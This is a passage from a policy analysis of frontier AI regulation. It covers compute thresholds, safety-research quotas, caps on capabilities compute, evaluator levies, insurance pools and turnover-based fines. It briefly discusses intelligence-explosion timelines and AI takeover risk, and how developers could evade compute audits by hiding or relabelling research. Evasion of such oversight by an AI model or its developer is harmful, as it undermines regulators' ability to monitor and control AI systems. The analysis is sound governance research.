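If software efficiency improves threefold a year and chips improve 1.49-fold, d is about 4.5 for cost. For the number of operations, d is 3, because cheaper chips don't reduce the operations a model needs. The last column uses Epoch AI's guess that software improves tenfold a year.

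| First model with the capability | Threshold | Months until it drops below, software improving 3× | Months until it drops below, software improving 10× |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | $100m | 18 | 10 |
| 10^27 operations | 10^26 operations | 25 | 12 |

On these assumptions, a fixed threshold would cover new models with that capability for one to two years. Copying shortens that period considerably, since open-weight developers have recently trailed the frontier by four to seven months.

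A fixed threshold also starts to cover models that are no longer remarkable. CSIS reports that in May 2026 Epoch AI tracked three models above 10^26 operations and about 15 between the EU and American thresholds. These counts are almost certainly too low, because companies such as Anthropic rarely disclose their training compute. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A regulator with a small staff would then spend much of its time on ordinary models while missing efficient new ones.

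Caputo is more concerned about a change in how developers improve models. Scaling up pretraining, the initial training on huge amounts of text, forced them to gather scarce chips and power. Scaling laws also let regulators roughly predict what a larger run would produce. In early 2025, Caputo saw signs that this period was ending, as good training text ran short and companies turned to reasoning models.

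More pretraining compute still helps, but Caputo was right that other stages would matter more. Ball and Ramakrishnan report estimates that training after that first stage grew from about 1% of a model's training compute to between 10% and 20%. The state laws count this later training but not the compute a model uses while answering, even though reasoning models often do better when they use more of it. That compute still costs money, so a test based on a developer's total compute spending would reflect the change.

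Regulators can keep a threshold useful by updating it, but they have been slow to do so. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can change the EU threshold itself. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. By April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to a change, even though tens of models were about to pass the existing limit, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that thresholds are imperfect but often necessary, and that governments should be ready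 to replace the metric as well as change the number.

### Whether the exemptions spare start-ups

A high threshold is supposed to leave small companies alone. *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults* (Frazier, 2026) notes that start-ups dispute that it does, but gives no evidence of what the laws have cost them.

Most AI start-ups' direct costs should be close to zero for now. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that New York's law doesn't cover companies that only use, host or build on other developers' models, as most start-ups do. Training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $130 million at the laboratory's prices, so a company that can do it can also afford to publish a short report.

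Start-ups have a better case about indirect and future burdens. A large customer might demand the same safety documents from every supplier, whatever the law requires. And if chips keep improving at their recent rate, a training run of 10^26 operations will cost about $27 million by 2030. Much smaller companies would then have the basic duties, unless legislators raised the threshold. This is a reason to keep thresholds up to date, but a weak reason to abolish them, since without one the law would have to cover either every developer or none.

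### When cost is a good guide to risk

Spending on research and compute is a good guide to which developers will reach a new capability first and where the largest internal risks are. A company that runs thousands of AI agents on its own research can cause trouble before it sells anything. Revenue is a worse guide to both because it does not measure internal research.

Cost becomes a poor guide for regulators once other developers can copy a capability cheaply, which at the recent pace takes four to seven months. Regulators who need a year to respond can use spending to decide whose models to test first, but by the time they have a spending-based rule ready, models too cheap for it to cover may have the same capability. They would then need to designate models by capability, regardless of cost. Among the laws compared, only the EU AI Act provides that power, and the Commission has to notice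 a model before it can designate it.

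## Safety duties that grow with a developer's spending

A spending threshold determines which developers have safety duties, but it doesn't increase those duties for the biggest spenders. Legislators could do that with a capital-linked obligation, a duty whose trigger or size depends on a developer's spending, revenue, valuation or compute. If money helps developers outrun oversight, such a rule would require developers with more money to fund more oversight or accept stricter limits.

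The table applies five designs to a hypothetical developer with $50 billion in revenue. The developer spends $40 billion a year on compute, including $25.6 billion (64%) on capabilities research and $1.6 billion (4%) on safety research. The levy and buffer rates are also hypothetical.

| Design | Formula | Effect on the developer | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum safety share | Safety gets at least a third of research | At least $9.1bn for safety | Proposal |
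| Compute cap | Capabilities research gets at most 15% of compute | At most $6bn for capabilities | Proposal |
| Evaluator levy | 0.5% of compute spending | $200m a year | Proposal |
| Capital buffer | 10% of compute spending | $4bn set aside | Proposal |
| Turnover-based fine | Up to 3% of turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | Up to $1.5bn | Law in the EU |

### A minimum share for safety research

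In a 2024 article in *Science*, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, as Gan (2026) recounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*. If S is spending on safety research and Q is spending on capabilities research, the rule is

S ≥ (S + Q)/3, which is the same as S ≥ Q/2.

The hypothetical developer could comply by moving $7.5 billion from capabilities to safety, or by leaving capabilities spending unchanged and spending another $11.2 billion on safety. A developer that can raise money easily would probably prefer the second option, which would leave the response window the same length. The rule could still shorten response time if the extra research produced tests and safeguards that regulators could use.

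Gan compares taking compute for safety from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In a scenario where development at full speed carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety, mostly early on, cuts the chance to 51%. Capabilities research becomes the better source if it already uses most of the compute, because customers then lose relatively little from a cut. By this reasoning, one frontier lab should take the compute from capabilities research, since its 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to something other than serving paying customers. The risk percentages are based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so they are useful for comparing policies but are not forecasts.

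A fixed pledge to safety research becomes a smaller share of a developer's compute as the developer grows. In 2023 OpenAI pledged that over four years it would use 20% of the compute it had secured so far for research on controlling superintelligence. If that meant 20% of its capacity at the end of 2023, the same amount was about 2% of its capacity two years later. OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for this research in 2024, and Fortune reported that the team never got the promised compute. A legal minimum would have to be a share of current spending, and someone would have to check that developers met it.

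The easiest way to game the rule is to relabel research as safety work. But even an honest developer could spend a third of its budget on projects that achieve little. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, points out that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger. A spending rule therefore guarantees effort, but how much that effort reduces the danger is uncertain.

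### A cap on compute for capabilities research

A cap restricts capabilities research directly, so a developer can't comply by raising more money for safety. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), by two members of the AI Futures Project, presents the most concrete version. Developers would disclose how they use their compute, an outside auditor would check the figures, and developers would then move compute away from capabilities research.

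1. **Log the work.** The developer records every job on its chips, including how many chip-hours it used, who ran it, and on what type of chip. For research jobs it also keeps the code and data, and a record of any AI agents the job started.
2. **Classify it.** The developer converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on an H100. AI classifiers and human reviewers then separate capabilities research from other work, and the developer estimates how much hardware sat idle.
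3. **Disclose the shares.** The developer publishes the results, its methods and an estimate of the error.
4. **Have them audited.** An independent auditor checks the disclosure.

In the longer version on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the disclosures every two weeks, with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects that the developer says are not capabilities research. The disclosures would first go in the safety frameworks that California already requires, and later in financial filings or another channel where a false statement has serious legal consequences.

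The 64% figure comes from their example disclosure for an invented developer. Under a 15% cap, that developer would have to move $19.6 billion a year of compute to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research. It could sell much of that compute to customers, so the cap would cost it far less than leaving the chips idle would.

### Why a 15% cap might buy about a year

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI. For this estimate, they assume that such an explosion is coming and that developers obey the cap from the start.

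The arithmetic behind a delay of this size is fairly simple. Suppose a cap cuts the share of compute for capabilities research from x to c, and the developer's total compute grows by a factor of g each year. The developer gets back to its old amount of research compute after

ln(x/c)/ln(g) years.

If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, g is 4. Cutting x from 64% to 15% then sets the developer back by 12.6 months. This delay is an upper limit in Gan's model, because the developer also makes some progress while its compute grows back.

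The actual delay depends on how much research slows down with less compute. In Gan's companion paper on competing labs, quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research. By that rule, the cap would delay an 18-month takeoff by about nine months, to 27 months. If software kept improving threefold a year regardless of the cap, effective compute would normally grow 12-fold a year, and the earlier formula for larger budgets gives a delay of only about seven months.

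These calculations make a year look plausible but somewhat optimistic. They are not fully independent evidence, because Gan's model also relies on the AI Futures Project's estimate of an 18-month takeoff. It is also uncertain whether there would be an intelligence explosion to delay. GovAI's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models an explosion in which better software alone keeps progress accelerating, without more chips or human researchers, and this happened in 49% of the simulations.

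A fixed cap also gives only a one-time delay. Like a one-time change in budget, it would hardly change the response window for capabilities that first appear later. Regulators would still gain up to a year for laws already in progress, and longer windows for capabilities that had shown their first signs before the cap began.

The cap would have to keep tightening to slow growth permanently. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) finds that halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the length of tasks AI can do. That result assumes software progress depends on compute for experiments, which rules out an explosion driven by software alone. For the invented developer's research compute to double once a year instead of twice, the cap would have to fall from 15% to 7.5% after one year and 3.75% after two.

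Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the situation urgent, and they aren't very confident in any particular detail. They think a year would most likely not be enough to prevent AI from taking over, so governments should use that year to set up something more durable.

### Hidden chips and fuzzy labels

An auditor has to check that the developer labels its known compute correctly and that it has no other compute. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every way of slowing AI development needs both checks. For example, a developer could obey a ban on using its newest model for research in one data centre and break it in another. It could also disguise research as customer service by selling model access to an outside firm that does the research and sends back the results.

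Measuring compute seems feasible. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things outsiders can verify now or soon. Chan and colleagues expect developers to track their compute carefully anyway, to control costs and plan ahead. They see categorising it as the main difficulty.

Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They argue that additional measures could bring the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the hypothetical developer could hide $2.4 billion of capabilities research on top of the $6 billion it was allowed. The cap would still cut its capabilities research by two-thirds.

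Some research is also hard to classify as safety or capabilities work, even in good faith. Training a model on human feedback began partly as safety research, but it also made chatbots far more useful. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, don't think a precise boundary is possible. They would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than miss real capabilities research, and they would ignore work that uses very little compute. This rule is sensible for an auditor, but safety research that might also improve capabilities would have to compete for space under the cap, and developers might drop it.

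Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, suggest a way to avoid the labelling problem. A developer would use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose code and results it publishes, with limited exceptions. Auditors wouldn't have to judge whether a project was really about safety, because a developer gains little from capabilities research that its rivals can read. The hypothetical developer would have at most $2 billion left for private research. But publication would work badly for some safety research, such as a study of how to get past a model's safeguards.

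Safety and capabilities work can be told apart well enough to measure a large cut, but not a small one. A cut from 64% to a 15% cap would be detectable even with quite a lot of mislabelling, but a cut from 64% to 60% could be smaller than the labelling error.

### Caps, gates and speed limits

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) compares three ways to slow frontier AI development and recommends combining them in sequence. The last column draws on Gan's list of what a regulator has to observe under different rules.

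| Method | How it works | What overseers need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Input limit | Developers put fewer resources into improving AI | How they use their compute |
| Safety gate | Developers have to meet a safety standard before going further | How dangerous the system is |
| Speed limit | Developers may make only so much progress at a time | How capable their internal models are |

Leicht thinks input limits are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but warns that they seem fairly easy to game. Gates and speed limits are closer to what regulators care about, but they depend on tests, and tests of GPT-5.6 Sol gave estimates that differed more than twentyfold. An input limit that auditors can check roughly may therefore be a better first step than a gate nobody can measure, as long as regulators don't stop there. Leicht expects that without a prepared plan, politicians alarmed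 by AI's speed will eventually do something blunt, such as shutting down a lab.

Another option is a waiting period before a developer can use a new model for its own research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) use the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day wait by 37 days. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on AI R&D compute as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and favours using both. The cap would slow research immediately, and the wait would have longer-lasting benefits.

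### A levy for independent evaluators

The levy is a percentage of a developer's yearly compute spending. At a hypothetical rate of 0.5%, a developer that spends $40 billion would pay $200 million, more than twice the yearly budget of the UK AI Security Institute.

The levy would barely slow the developer. By the earlier formula, with a g of 16, losing 0.5% of its compute budget would delay it by less than a day. The levy would mainly shorten response time, since evaluators could build difficult tests before a model exists and examine several developers at once.

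The money would also make evaluators more independent. Stan (2026), in *California is deciding who may verify AI*, reports that METR's investigation of an OpenAI incident used $400,000 of tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for their models. OpenAI paid for the credits METR used. Rosenbacke and colleagues want checkers whom the developer neither pays nor controls, even if they work in its building. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a central body to accredit and fund evaluators. If a pooled levy funded this body, it could assign evaluators to developers, and evaluators would not lose clients by publishing unfavorable findings.

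American drug regulation is a useful precedent for a levy on AI developers that funds evaluators. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers. The median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001, according to the US Government Accountability Office. Other changes may have contributed to the drop. The fees also came with review deadlines, so critics worry that the agency now depends on the industry and feels pressure to approve drugs quickly. An AI levy should therefore be compulsory and not depend on how fast evaluators finish.

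A developer might avoid the levy by getting a partner to buy the compute, so the law would have to charge whoever uses the chips. The more serious objection is that evaluators lack authority and access more than they lack money, so a developer could still ignore their reports even if they had more funding.

### Licensed private evaluators

Governments could also let private firms do much of the regulating. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, recommends regulatory markets, in which private firms develop and sell regulatory services. In the usual version, the government sets the goals, licenses these firms and requires developers to hire one. Investors could then put money into overseeing AI as well as building it.

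Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a voluntary scheme in which developers that meet a private certifier's standards would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. The government would authorise and oversee several certifiers, which would compete on cost, technical standards and ways of checking compliance. Ball argues that a single government regulator is unlikely to adapt quickly enough.

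Developers may hire the most lenient certifier. Credit rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis, when the banks that created risky mortgage securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. Ball includes safeguards against certifiers competing to lower their standards, but legal protection makes any failure more harmful, because a lenient certificate could leave victims with nobody to sue. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could do more to protect AI companies than people.

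Licensing evaluators works best if the government can withdraw their licences and someone other than the developer chooses the evaluator. Licensing could then shorten response time considerably, because several firms could work in parallel and pay salaries that a government agency can't. In 2026, California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill to certify independent verifiers by 2028. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls of such audits.

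### Insurance, bonds and capital buffers

Insurance, bonds and capital buffers make a developer provide for harm before it happens. An insurer charges more for riskier behaviour, a bond is money the developer loses if it causes harm, and a buffer is capital it must keep available to pay victims. Any of them could encourage caution and so lengthen the response window. An insurer would also want to inspect the developer, which could help regulators notice problems sooner.

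A simple insurance premium is

P = p·L·(1 + m),

where p is the yearly chance of a loss, L is the size of the loss and m covers the insurer's costs and profit. Suppose L is $100 billion and m is 0.5. If p is 1 in 1,000, the premium is $150 million a year. But with no such disasters on record, one expert might say 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. The premium would then be anywhere from $15 million to $1.5 billion.

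Even with a good estimate of p, insurers would struggle to cover the loss. Natural catastrophes caused about $137 billion in insured losses worldwide in 2024, according to the reinsurer Swiss Re, and this single event would add most of that amount again. Insurers also rely on their customers having accidents at different times, but a flaw in one popular model could affect millions of users at once.

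Insurers have been cautious. In late 2025, several large American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from ordinary business policies, and standard exclusions for generative AI became available in January 2026. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks. The invented developer spends that much on compute in under three days. Specialist insurers do sell policies for smaller losses, such as those from a chatbot's mistakes.

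Nuclear power shows that a compulsory scheme can start without good data. When the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor, and the government promised another $500 million. The present scheme has two layers.

- Each nuclear site has about $500 million of private insurance.
- If an accident costs more, the operators of every reactor in the country share the cost, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together the layers provide about $16 billion.

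The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress would have to decide whether to help the remaining victims. In 2024 Cristian Trout, a researcher on AI and insurance, proposed a similar arrangement for AI. Developers would have to carry insurance and would be liable for catastrophes without proof of negligence, but only up to a limit.

If six developers each agreed to pay $4 billion after a disaster at any one of them, they would have a pool of $24 billion without having to estimate p. Each would also have good reason to check its rivals' safety, and the expertise to do it. These checks might be more valuable than the pool, which could be far too small. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, compensation came to more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times the 120 billion yen of cover that Japanese law had required, and the government had to support the plant's owner.

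A capital buffer has the same weakness. The hypothetical developer could keep its $4 billion in government bonds, so the yearly cost would be only the gap between what the bonds earn and the return investors expect. If that gap were five percentage points, the buffer would cost $200 million a year, as much as the levy, but would not pay for any evaluators. It would hardly limit growth, unlike China's rule that online lenders fund 30% of their joint loans. A developer could also put its most dangerous research in a small subsidiary with few assets, unless the law made the parent company liable.

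Compulsory insurance makes sense for losses that insurers can price, and a shared pool could extend it to larger ones. Neither is enough for a catastrophe that money can't repair, so governments would also need rules that directly prevent such a catastrophe.

### Fines that grow with turnover

As a formula, the EU AI Act's maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is

F = max(€15 million, 0.03 × T),

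where T is worldwide turnover in the previous financial year. With $50 billion of turnover, the invented developer risks up to $1.5 billion, or about two weeks of its compute spending. California's law doesn't scale its penalties in this way. The maximum there is $1 million per violation, which the developer spends on compute in 13 minutes.

A fine lengthens the response window only if it deters a developer from releasing a model too early. Suppose breaking a rule would earn the developer an extra $600 million. The maximum fine would deter it only if the chance of paying that fine were above 40%, and regulators often ask for less than the maximum. The EU's data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, but the largest penalty against Meta so far, €1.2 billion in 2023, was about 1.1% of its revenue in the previous year.

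Developers face smaller maximum fines before they start selling. A lab with no revenue that spends $3 billion a year on research risks a fine of at most €15 million, about two days of that spending. Legislators could close this gap by basing the maximum on turnover or compute spending, whichever is higher.

A fine also comes after the violation, sometimes years after. Fines are most useful for enforcing other duties, such as honest compute disclosures, because an auditor can find a false figure before anyone gets hurt.

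### Whether the rules would protect the richest firms

Levies and fines that grow with spending or revenue are lower for small developers, but compliance costs may not shrink in proportion. If logging and audits cost a hypothetical $20 million a year, they would add 0.05% to a developer's $40 billion compute bill, but 4% to a $500 million one.

A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research also favours large companies. At 15%, a company with $200 billion of compute may use $30 billion for this research, five times as much as the hypothetical developer may. A company with many customers can also use the freed compute to serve them. Leicht notes that Mark Zuckerberg has suggested Meta might shift compute from research to serving customers, and that cynics might see this as convenient for a company better at distributing products than at making breakthroughs.

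Legislators could reduce both problems by giving every developer a fixed allowance of research compute, such as $2 billion, and applying the percentage only above it. Large developers would still have an advantage, as they do now. The allowance would also exempt efficient followers, who can match many frontier capabilities within months.

### What happens if rivals abroad are exempt

A national cap could give foreign developers time to catch up. The AI Futures Project, as reported by Gan, estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead and that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped progressing. Lifland and colleagues note that the catch-up time is longer than the lead partly because a stalled leader leaves rivals with weaker models to distill and less to steal. On these estimates, a one-year delay would use up most or all of the advantage.

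Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China. If developers in both countries used 64% of their compute for capabilities research and only the American ones cut their share to 15%, the United States would still have about twice as much research compute as China. Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while the United States does not. Each of four equal American developers would then have only about half as much research compute as a single Chinese project. The American advantage therefore makes a temporary cap feasible, but the cap would still carry risk.

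A year may not be enough, even if no rival catches up. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, and therefore probably an international agreement.

Until there is one, a country can at least apply its rules to foreign companies that want its customers. Hadfield proposes a national register of frontier models and penalties for businesses that buy an unregistered one. A government could then stop the sale of a dangerous model by suspending its registration. It could also require developers, wherever they are based, to pay the levy or pass an audit to register a model. It would still have no control over research in a foreign lab with no customers in the country.
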